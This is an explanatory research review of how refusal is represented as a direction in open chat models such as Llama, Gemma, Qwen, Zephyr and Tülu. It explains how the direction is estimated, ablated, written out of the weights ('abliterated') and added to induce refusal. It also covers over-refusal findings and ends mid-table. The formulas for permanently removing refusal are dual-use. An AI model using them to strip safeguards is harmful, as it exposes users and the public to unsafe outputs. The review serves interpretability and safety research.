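# Removing and Steering Refusal in Chat Models: How Results Differ Across Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Zephyr and Tulu, and Why

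## Chat models, refusal, and the ways they were trained

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. It answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. When they erased one direction from the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the model began to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

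Erasing refusal works almost completely on some models and only partly on others, and nobody has settled why. One possible explanation is how each developer trained its model. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) compared four tools for removing refusal on sixteen models and hypothesised that models trained by direct preference optimisation alone should lose their refusals more readily than models trained with human feedback. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing what these methods are and which models were actually trained with each.

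### What a chat model is made of

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text in whatever way resembles its training data, so it may answer the question or add more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on conversations. This second phase, post-training, produces the chat model and most of its refusals.

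Several teams can post-train the same base model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built its chat model Zephyr on Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of ordinary size. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which works on each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the residual stream at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, then, in the notation of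 Arditi and colleagues,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The equations leave out some details, notably the steps that rescale the vectors between additions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Because each part only adds to the residual stream, what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The residual stream is a vector, so one can measure how far a prompt pushes it along any direction. A refusal direction is one along which that distance affects whether the model refuses.

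A chat model reads a conversation as one long string of tokens. Developers mark who is speaking with a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that opens and closes the user's turn and introduces the model's reply. The tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. Arditi and colleagues take their measurements at these tokens, where the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything.

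A base model has to learn the template during post-training, and it can fail to. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of its model trained without the usual first stage of post-training. That version answered a riddle about a race, then printed the template's markers over and over.

Many templates also have a slot for a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that sets general terms such as tone, persona or forbidden subjects. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta asked annotators to write their own system prompts for Llama 3 and to judge whether the model followed them over a whole conversation. Arditi and colleagues note that Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while the default prompt of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, is minimal.

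Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and researchers often detect them by searching for those phrases. Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Tülu 3's developers trained it not to comply with incomplete requests, requests it cannot support, or requests that treat it as a human being. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline factual questions that it kept getting wrong.

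*Llama 2* (2023) defines a false refusal as turning down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. Meta's researchers wrote 210 borderline prompts to provoke false refusals, including a request for the recipe of a sweet called Christmas Crack. On ordinary prompts, the false refusal rate was only about 0.05%, even with all the safety data in the training mix. The rate was much higher on the borderline prompts, and adding more safety data raised it on both sets.

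### Four ways to train a chat model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model $\pi$ on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to the example answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. People may write the answers, or a stronger model may generate them. SFT on answers from a stronger model is called distilled SFT. To teach refusal, a developer includes harmful prompts paired with suitable refusals. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote a few thousand such demonstrations, and Meta stopped there because the model's own safe answers had already become more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

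Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer first trains a separate reward model $r$ on these choices, so that the chosen answer $y_c$ gets a higher score than the rejected answer $y_r$. Then the chat model writes answers of its own, and the training maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

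The second term penalises drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm. RLHF therefore rewards whatever the reward model has learned to score highly. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score when a prompt was tagged for possible unsafe content or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

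Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of data as RLHF, a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, but needs no reward model and no fresh answers from the chat model. It maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In words, the training rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were before the stage began. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, present DPO as an equivalent way to pursue the objective of RLHF, which is one reason why the two names blur in practice.

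Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. It also uses prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training rewards imitation of the preferred answer, as SFT does, and adds a term that rewards a high ratio of the preferred answer's odds to the rejected answer's odds, where an answer with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. ORPO does not use a reference model.

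None of these four objectives includes a term for harm. A model learns to refuse only to the extent that its data contain refusals among the responses that the method rewards, so two models trained with the same method can differ widely in how much they learned to refuse. Lambert and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. When they left the safety datasets out of its SFT mix, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its other skills stayed about the same. With the safety datasets included, the average fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO, although the DPO data also contained safety prompts.

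Even data that developers label as safety data may be only loosely related to refusal. In Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2, annotators chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in 18% of cases. Both answers were safe in 47% of cases, and both were unsafe in 35%.

### What the developers say they did

The table shows each developer's account of its post-training next to the labels other researchers have given the same model family. The accounts for Llama 2, Zephyr and Tülu 3 come directly from the developers. Those for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and for the safety data of Llama 3, come from the summary of the technical reports in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of how further fine-tuning affects safety. Arditi and colleagues use two labels, "aligned by preference optimization" and "aligned by fine-tuning", taken from earlier work by Meade and colleagues. Young lists the stages by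 name. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives a reward only when a check confirms the answer, for example in mathematics. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another.

| Family and developer | Post-training | Safety data | Label in Arditi and colleagues | Label in Young |
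|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta) | SFT, then RLHF: rejection sampling, with PPO added in the last rounds | Safety demonstrations, safety comparisons, a separate safety reward model, safety context distillation | Preference optimisation | None |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | SFT, then DPO | Pretraining text filtered for unsafe content; SFT and DPO data for refusing unsafe prompts and answering borderline ones | Preference optimisation (3) | SFT + RLHF + DPO (3.1) |
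| Gemma 1 and 2 (Google) | SFT and RLHF | Safety as one criterion in the choice of data; no specific safety fine-tuning described | Preference optimisation (1) | SFT (1 and 2) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Fine-tuning with GRPO | Data curated for truthfulness, helpfulness, safety and debiasing | Fine-tuning (first generation) | SFT + RLHF (2.5 and 3) |
| Mistral Instruct (Mistral AI) | Instruction fine-tuning | None mentioned | None | SFT + DPO (7B v0.3) |
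| Zephyr 7B β (Hugging Face) | SFT, then DPO | None; the team removed the "in-built alignment" of its datasets | None | DPO-only |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 110,983 of 939,344 SFT prompts and 63,695 of 425,145 DPO prompts | None | None |
| OLMo 2 Instruct (Allen Institute for AI) | The Tülu 3 recipe | As in Tülu 3, with adjustments | None | None |

In rejection sampling (first row), the model writes several answers, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on that one. In safety context distillation, the model answers a harmful prompt with a safety instruction in front of it, and the developer then fine-tunes it on the safer answer with the instruction removed, so that the weights produce part of the effect a system prompt would have.

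Only Tülu 3 has safety data that readers can count. Safety prompts make up roughly 12% of its SFT prompts and 15% of its DPO prompts, and the institute released them for anyone to inspect. Developers of most of the other families describe their safety data in only a sentence or two, so the amounts can't be compared. The names of the training recipes don't predict behaviour well either. Lambert and colleagues ran the same six safety tests on other developers' models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.2, Qwen 2.5 7B 75.0 and Gemma 2 9B 75.5, although the three were trained differently. Ministral 8B, from Mistral AI, scored 56.2.

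### Labels that disagree

Arditi and colleagues class Gemma 7B as preference-optimised, while Young lists both it and Gemma 2 9B as SFT. Google reports using RLHF as well as SFT, which supports Arditi and colleagues; Young's label omits the RLHF stage. The error doesn't affect Young's own figures, because neither Gemma model is among the eight for which he reports refusal rates. But anyone who pooled the two studies and sorted the models by label would put Gemma 7B in both groups.

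Other disagreements come more from versions and definitions. One study lists Qwen as fine-tuned and the other as RLHF-trained, but the models belong to different generations, so both labels may be right. Young labels Yi-1.5, a Chinese model, "SFT + RLHF" in his table of models and "RLHF+DPO" in his discussion. For Llama 3.1 he lists RLHF and DPO together. Meta trained reward models on human preferences for Llama 3 and used them to select answers for fine-tuning, but its researchers tried PPO and preferred DPO. Llama 3.1 therefore counts as an RLHF model if the term covers any use of human preferences, but not if it covers only reinforcement learning against a reward model. Tunstall and colleagues list the first Mistral Instruct as distilled SFT in one table and mark its alignment as not publicly known in another.

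Zephyr's label matters most because Young's hypothesis about training methods depends on this one model. He calls it "DPO-only", but Tunstall and colleagues first trained it with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. They then applied DPO using the 64,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, each with four answers from language models that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The best-rated answer was the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three was the rejected one.

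A version of Zephyr trained with DPO but without SFT, which is what the label describes, failed and kept printing its template. It scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, while the same DPO stage after SFT scored 7.00. The released Zephyr went through one pass of SFT and three of DPO.

Zephyr's data sets it apart. Tunstall and colleagues wanted a helpful model and say they did not consider safety. They filtered UltraChat partly because a model trained on all of it would preface its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. On the Hugging Face model card for *zephyr-7b-beta*, the team adds that removing the "in-built alignment" of the datasets raised the MT-Bench score, and warns that the model will probably produce problematic text on request. (Young quotes both remarks but attributes them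 to the paper.) Some refusals may have survived the filtering, since the models that produced the data refuse requests themselves, but the team did not set out to teach Zephyr to refuse. The paper's own examples show it complying with a request of harmful intent, and Tunstall and colleagues suggest that adding adversarial safety examples to the DPO stage would probably help.

By their developers' accounts, Zephyr and Llama 3.1 were both trained with SFT and then DPO. Young nevertheless contrasts Zephyr, which he treats as a DPO-only model and which loses nearly all its refusals, with Llama 3.1, which he labels "RLHF+DPO" and which keeps more of them. He suggests that training in several stages spreads safety more widely through a model, but grants that firmer conclusions would need more DPO-only models. Adding models seems unlikely to be enough, though, because the obvious difference between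 these two is that Meta trained Llama 3.1 to refuse and Hugging Face did not train Zephyr to do so. A model with few refusals to begin with may lose them easily, however it was trained.

A ranking of released models alone cannot show whether differences in removing refusal depend on the training method, because the base model, architecture, system prompt and safety data also differ between developers. The cleanest test would train several models from the same base on the same refusal examples and vary only the training method.

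## How a refusal direction is found, removed and added

Researchers compare how easily models lose their refusals by applying roughly the same procedure to each. They estimate a direction from two sets of prompts, then count the refusals that remain after removing it or appear after adding it. The choices made at each step can suit one model and not another, so a model may look resistant only because the estimate or the edit was poor.

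Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal "circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 post that previewed their paper, reports that they traced a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it. They then turned to features, the properties of a text that a model represents in its activations. They guessed that very different harmful requests all trigger one intermediate feature, something like "should refuse", which then causes the refusal. If refusal depends on this feature, erasing it should block refusals and injecting it should cause them. To find it, they relied on the linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption in the field that models represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations.

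### Estimating the direction

The estimate starts from two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran the chat model on each prompt $t$ and recorded the residual stream $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ at every layer $l$ and every post-instruction token position $i$. Then they averaged the recordings within each set and subtracted:

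$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

The vector $r_i^{(l)}$ is the difference-in-means. Averaging reduces the influence of details specific to a single prompt, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common, such as the chat template. The resulting vector should include the model's tendency to refuse, but it can also include the harmfulness of the request, its subject and its wording, and the formula does not separate these.

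The length of a difference-in-means vector $r$ is the distance between the two means. Ablation uses only the vector's direction, $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$, while addition also uses its length.

The formula gives a separate vector for every combination of layer and token position. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and its template puts five tokens after the request, so it has 160 candidates, which can differ a good deal. In the preview post's rough account, early layers represent individual tokens, middle layers build more abstract features, and the last layers turn these into the next words. A vector from an early layer may therefore reflect vocabulary more than any decision to refuse.

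### Choosing one candidate

Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they had kept out of the estimate. Writing and judging full answers for all of them would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut. Each model family tends to open its refusals with the same token, such as the "I" in "I cannot". (Qwen needed two tokens; one was enough for each of the other families.) If $P$ is the probability that the model's first token is one of these, the refusal score is the log-odds

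$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A score above zero means that the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal token. The chosen direction is the one whose ablation lowers the score most on harmful prompts, among candidates that meet other conditions. Adding the direction on harmless prompts must make the model more likely than not to open with a refusal. Ablating it on harmless prompts must barely change the model's next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Without that last condition, refusals might drop only because the edit had broken the model.

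They also exclude directions from the final layers, because a direction there might only encode the word "I". Erasing it would stop the model from opening with a stock phrase without changing why it refuses. As a further check, they asked an edited Llama 3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence. It did so word for word, which suggests that the edit had not simply blocked the phrase.

In the preview post, the team chose the direction only for how well it removed refusal, then used the same direction to induce refusal. The paper set additional conditions for choosing a direction, so its finding that a direction both removes and induces refusal comes partly from the selection, although the team confirmed the finding on separate prompts.

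### Removing and adding it

Directional ablation erases the component of an activation along the chosen direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x.$$

The number $\hat r^{\top}x$ is how far the activation $x$ extends along $\hat r$. Multiplying $\hat r$ by this number gives the part of $x$ that lies along the direction. The formula subtracts that part and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every token position in every layer, once after the attention part and once after the MLP part. Erasing the direction at only one layer would let later layers write it back.

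Activation addition moves the activations the other way:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}.$$

Here they intervene at only one layer, the one the vector came from, though again at every token position.

Other studies write the same operation with an adjustable strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds $\alpha\hat r$, where the researchers choose $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to the length of $r$ gives the formula above, and any other value gives a weaker or stronger push, so two studies that both report steering a model towards refusal may have added very different amounts. The preview post instead set each activation's component along $\hat r$ to the average found on harmful prompts. If a harmless prompt's activation already lies partway towards the harmful mean, adding $r$ overshoots this average.

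Weight orthogonalisation makes the removal permanent. Every part of a transformer that adds to the residual stream does so through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, whose columns are the vectors that the part combines to form its output. The edit erases the component along $\hat r$ from each column:

$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}} - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W_{\text{out}}.$$

The edit changes the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts, and any constant terms that these parts add. The edited model then needs no intervention while it runs. Users of open models call the result "abliterated", a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated".

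In a standard transformer, this edit and directional ablation produce the same model. Suppose the residual stream is $x_{\text{pre}}$ before some part adds its output, and that the part multiplies its input $u$ by $W_{\text{out}}$. Ablating the sum gives

$$(x_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{out}}u) - \hat r\hat r^{\top}(x_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{out}}u) = \big(x_{\text{pre}} - \hat r\hat r^{\top}x_{\text{pre}}\big) + W_{\text{out}}'\,u.$$

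If $x_{\text{pre}}$ already has no component along $\hat r$, the first bracket is just $x_{\text{pre}}$, and the whole expression equals what the edited matrix would have produced. The residual stream starts from the token vectors, which come from an edited matrix and so have no such component. Nothing that later parts of the model add has one either, so the argument holds at each step up to the last layer. Results measured while ablating a running model therefore also describe the edited weights.

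The proof assumes that a part's output is added to the sum unchanged. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that post-norm models rescale the output after the matrix produces it, which reintroduces some of the direction.

### Necessary and sufficient

Ablating the direction on harmful prompts tests whether the model needs it to refuse. If refusals stop, the direction is necessary for refusal on those prompts. Adding it on harmless prompts tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal when nothing in the request calls for one. Arditi and colleagues claim both necessity and sufficiency for their 13 models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by another team, confirms that adding a difference-in-means direction induces refusal on harmless prompts in every model tested, though directions learned by optimisation did slightly better in most of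 them.

Erasing a direction can stop refusals even when adding it doesn't cause them, and the reverse can also happen. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace parts of a model's activations, explains the general problem with logic gates, and the same reasoning applies to refusal. Suppose a model refuses only when two signals, A and B, are both present. Erasing A stops refusals, but adding A to a harmless prompt doesn't cause one because B is still missing, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either signal is enough by itself, adding A to a harmless prompt causes a refusal, but erasing A from a harmful prompt leaves B to trigger one, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

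The selection rule that Arditi and colleagues used rejects any candidate direction that fails to induce refusal, so it favours directions without this split. It could reject a direction that disables refusal when erased, if that direction is one half of an "A and B" pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in searches that restore components one at a time, which miss such a pair or recover only one of its members.

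In their own scores, a direction can do much better on one test than on the other. When they ablated the chosen direction in Llama 3 70B, the average refusal score on harmful prompts fell to −7.8, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1 in 2,500 of the model opening with a refusal. When they added the direction, the score on harmless prompts reached only 0.126, barely better than even odds. The same procedure brought Llama 3 8B to 7.7, the four Qwen models to between 1.1 and 1.9, and the two Gemma models to 6.7 and 6.9. Scores from different families are only loosely comparable because each family has its own refusal tokens, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two Llama 3 models.

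The Llama 3 70B score could mean that refusal in this model needs a second signal, or it could result from how addition works. Ablation acts at every layer and removes all of the component there. Addition acts at one layer and adds a fixed amount, the distance between the two means at that layer. If that distance is short, or later layers counteract the change, addition will do little even when the direction is the right one. One score at one strength isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a weak result from addition is weaker evidence than a strong one.

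Necessity also depends on which prompts a researcher tries, since a direction can be necessary for refusing one type of request and irrelevant to another. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of more specific features. Removing 250 features that lay along one part of the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, while refusals of prompts about the model itself stayed at 100%. Removing 250 features along another part cut refusals of prompts about the model itself to 35%, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed at 95%. Removing random features changed nothing. The drop to 35% overstates the change, because the researchers counted refusals by matching phrases. When a language model judged the same replies, most of the change was from formal refusals to softer deflections,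 and only 10% of the replies neither refused nor deflected.

Neither test establishes what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect and say that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that people have a word for. Some of their examples suggest harm. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical. A direction that only made refusal phrases more likely would not obviously lead the model to give such reasons. *There Is More to Refusal* uses both operations, but to test whether a direction is relevant "rather than to establish causal mediation".

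### Why zero is the wrong place to stop

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which may not be its typical value on harmless prompts. For example, if a residual stream has only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of $(4,2)$ and a harmless mean of $(1,2)$, the difference-in-means is $(3,0)$. The unit vector along it is $(1,0)$, so ablation sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. This moves the harmful mean to $(0,2)$, past the harmless mean. It also moves the harmless mean to $(0,2)$, although harmless prompts needed no correction.

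| Operation | Harmful mean goes to | Harmless mean goes to |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Ablation | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Subtracting the difference | (1, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Affine correction | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Subtracting the whole difference-in-means vector, which is activation addition with the sign reversed, moves the harmful mean exactly onto the harmless one. But it also moves the harmless mean three units from its original position, further than ablation does. Arditi and colleagues saw this side effect in practice. In Llama 3 8B, ablation and subtraction both cut the share of harmful prompts that drew a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. They then measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, on answers that the unedited model had written to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction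 had a higher loss than ablation in all 13 models.

The affine correction aims for the harmless mean itself. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that earlier methods took zero as the default value of a behaviour without justification. Typical activations are often far from zero, and the usual level of a behaviour in a network is rarely "none". They measure activations from a reference point instead, the harmless mean $\nu$, and edit them by

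$$x' = x - \hat r\hat r^{\top}x + \hat r\hat r^{\top}\nu + \alpha r.$$

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third puts back the harmless mean's component along the direction, and the last adds as much of the behaviour as the researcher wants. In the example the third term is $(1,0)$. With $\alpha = 0$, the point $(4,2)$ goes to $(0,2) + (1,0) = (1,2)$, and a prompt at $(2,3)$ goes to $(1,3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, every prompt gets the harmful mean's first coordinate, 4. The function is called affine because it has a constant term, $\hat r\hat r^{\top}\nu$. Plain ablation omits this constant, which makes no difference if the harmless mean has no component along $\hat r$, but in general, as Young puts it in his 2026 study, the direction carries part of the harmless mean.

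The values 0 and 1 come from Marshall and colleagues' requirement that, along the direction, the edited activations average to the harmless mean at $\alpha = 0$ and to the harmful mean at $\alpha = 1$. Meeting both conditions requires putting back exactly the harmless component and using the difference-in-means vector at its full length. They call the result standardised steering, meaning that one setting of $\alpha$ should give the same behaviour whatever the prompt. Plain addition does not do this, because at $\alpha = 0$ it changes nothing and the model still answers harmless questions and refuses harmful ones.

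They tried the correction on ten models, with Llama 3 70B judging which replies were refusals. On Llama 3 8B, it controlled refusal more tightly than addition did, though not perfectly. The two types of prompt behaved most alike when $\alpha$ was somewhat below 0 or above 1. The researchers suggest this may be because the estimated vectors are flawed or because ablation doesn't erase everything. They picked the layer by reading the model's output, and a poor choice had no effect or produced nonsense.

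The most striking result came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is not a transformer but a recurrent network that passes a running state from one token to the next. Plain ablation reduced its replies to strings of digits and fragments, while the affine version left them coherent. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This is only one model, however, and the transformers that Arditi and colleagues ablated stayed coherent. Their selection rule may have helped, because it rejects candidate directions whose ablation disturbs harmless replies, which can happen when the harmless mean along that direction is far from zero.

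*COSMIC* (2025), a study of how to choose refusal directions, compares plain ablation across many layers with the affine edit at a single layer. The affine edit needs the harmless mean at the layer where it is applied, and that mean changes from layer to layer. If only one method works on a model, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the cause is the affine edit's offset or the number of layers edited.

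### How the contrast prompts can spoil the estimate

All of these edits use $r$, which can reflect differences between the two prompt sets other than refusal. The harmful prompts are usually about hacking, weapons or fraud and the harmless ones about cooking, grammar or travel, so the difference in means mixes refusal with subject matter. An obvious remedy is to match the subjects of the two sets, so that subtracting the means cancels the topic and leaves the refusal.

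Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested topic-matched harmless prompts on Qwen 3.5 2B and found that they did not work. He sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts by hand for each, pairing hacking requests, for example, with questions about defensive security and network administration. For comparison, he used 400 general prompts not matched by subject. He extracted one direction per category by clustering, whereas Arditi and colleagues take a single average, and edited one layer at a time at several strengths. The unedited model refused all ten test prompts. Directions from the general prompts brought refusals to zero at six different layers. With directions from the matched prompts, the model still refused at least nine of the ten at every layer and strength. When he also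 made the matched directions perpendicular to one another, the model refused all ten.

Petrov's explanation is that the topic makes up most of the difference between the two sets. Matched prompts cancel the topic and leave a vector about ten times shorter, and he argues that removing so small a component disturbs the model less than its ordinary variation from token to token. But the ablation formulas use the unit vector $\hat r$, so a short vector removes exactly as much as a long one that points the same way. His explanation could hold if his software applied the vectors at their original length, in which case the failure is partly due to the implementation. Noise could also explain the failure. When the true difference is small, random variation in which prompts are in each set makes up a larger share of the estimate, so the estimated direction may be wrong.

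He built 18 pairs of prompts, each pair on a single topic, with one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered. He then compared the activation differences within these pairs with his extracted directions. By his measure, the general-prompt directions captured 68.9% of the refusal signal, and the matched directions, after the perpendicular step, captured 60.2%. That gap seems small compared with the difference between removing every refusal and removing none. It suggests that the matched directions were not wildly wrong, and that a problem with their scale is a more plausible explanation than a lack of refusal signal.

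The finding comes from only one author and one small model, with ten test prompts per setting. About three-quarters of that model's layers use a form of attention that ordinary transformers lack. A classifier also found that many of his "unmatched" prompts touched on the harmful categories. The result refutes the assumption that a better-controlled set of prompts must give a better direction, but it doesn't show that matching fails in Llama, Gemma or an older Qwen.

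Other evidence also suggests that the estimated direction depends on the contrast used to compute it. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) tests several ways to measure how alignment training shifts a model's activations. It compares the main direction of each shift with the difference-in-means direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors on the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simpler contrasts scored between 0.18 and 0.39 because a shift common to all prompts dominated them, and controlling for the chat template barely helped. Subtracting the common shift raised the similarity to 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, but only to 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

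Researchers can also sort prompts by whether the model refuses them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) did this for four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It took the difference between a model's activations on prompts it consistently refused and on prompts it consistently answered. Ablating this direction made all four models comply more often with harmful requests, although refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models.

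That contrast differs from the one Arditi and colleagues used, which sorted prompts by whether the request was harmful. They studied models that refuse nearly all harmful requests, so the two ways of sorting would have given much the same sets. In a model like Zephyr, whose developers did not train it to refuse, the harmful set would include many prompts that the model answers. The difference-in-means would then mostly reflect the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Finding few refusals after ablating it would reveal little about how refusal works in that model.

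## Reported results by model family and training label

Most of the published evidence on how far refusal can be removed from different chat models comes from three comparisons: Arditi and colleagues on 13 models, Young on eight, and a cybersecurity company on 24. All three group their models by training method. Models with the same label mostly respond differently, which is evidence against the training method determining how easily refusal can be removed.

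### Thirteen models under two labels

Arditi and colleagues chose 13 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Six are labeled "aligned by fine-tuning": Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B; and Yi 6B and 34B. The other seven are labeled "aligned by preference optimization": Gemma 2B and 7B; Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B; and Llama 3 8B and 70B.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests removal by giving every model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of harm. Each reply is scored once by searching for refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The test of addition uses 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Across the models, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. The paper plots each model's rate as a bar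 and does not list the values. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a bar can reach 5 percentage points, so the charts support the general finding better than a ranking of the models.

Arditi and colleagues give numerical values for the refusal scores they used to choose each direction. A lower score after ablation means a more complete removal of refusal, and a higher score after addition means a stronger push towards refusal.

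| Family (models) | Label | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (4) | Fine-tuning | −5.4 to −4.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Yi (2) | Fine-tuning | −6.7 and −11.1 | 2.0 and 1.9 |
| Gemma (2) | Preference optimisation | −14.4 and −12.2 | 6.7 and 6.9 |
| Llama 2 (3) | Preference optimisation | −5.3 to −4.4 | 2.8 to 5.9 |
| Llama 3 (2) | Preference optimisation | −9.7 and −7.8 | 7.7 and 0.1 |

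When refusal is removed, the models' scores do not split by training label. Llama 2 scores about the same as Qwen, which has the other label, and Gemma scores far below both. When refusal is added, six of the seven preference-optimised models score above all six fine-tuned ones, and the exception is Llama 3 70B. This difference may come from wording, because the score depends on how each family opens a refusal. Arditi and colleagues list "I'm sorry" as a typical opening for Qwen and Yi, the fine-tuned families, and "I cannot" for all the others.

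Editing the weights had little effect on general ability under either label. Nearly all the edited models stayed within the originals' 99% confidence intervals on tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. The exceptions, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, were both fine-tuned models, but two out of 13 is too few to show that the label was the cause.

### The gap between Llama 2 and Qwen

The clearest difference between families appears on HarmBench, a standardised benchmark for attacks on safety training. Arditi and colleagues tested six weight-edited models on 159 harmful requests and used the benchmark's own classifier to decide which replies counted as successful attacks. HarmBench specifies that each model should run with its default system prompt. Their results table also gives success rates for the unedited models, both when given the request alone and under GCG, an attack that searches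 for a string of text to append to each prompt.

| Model | Label | No attack | Edited weights | GCG |
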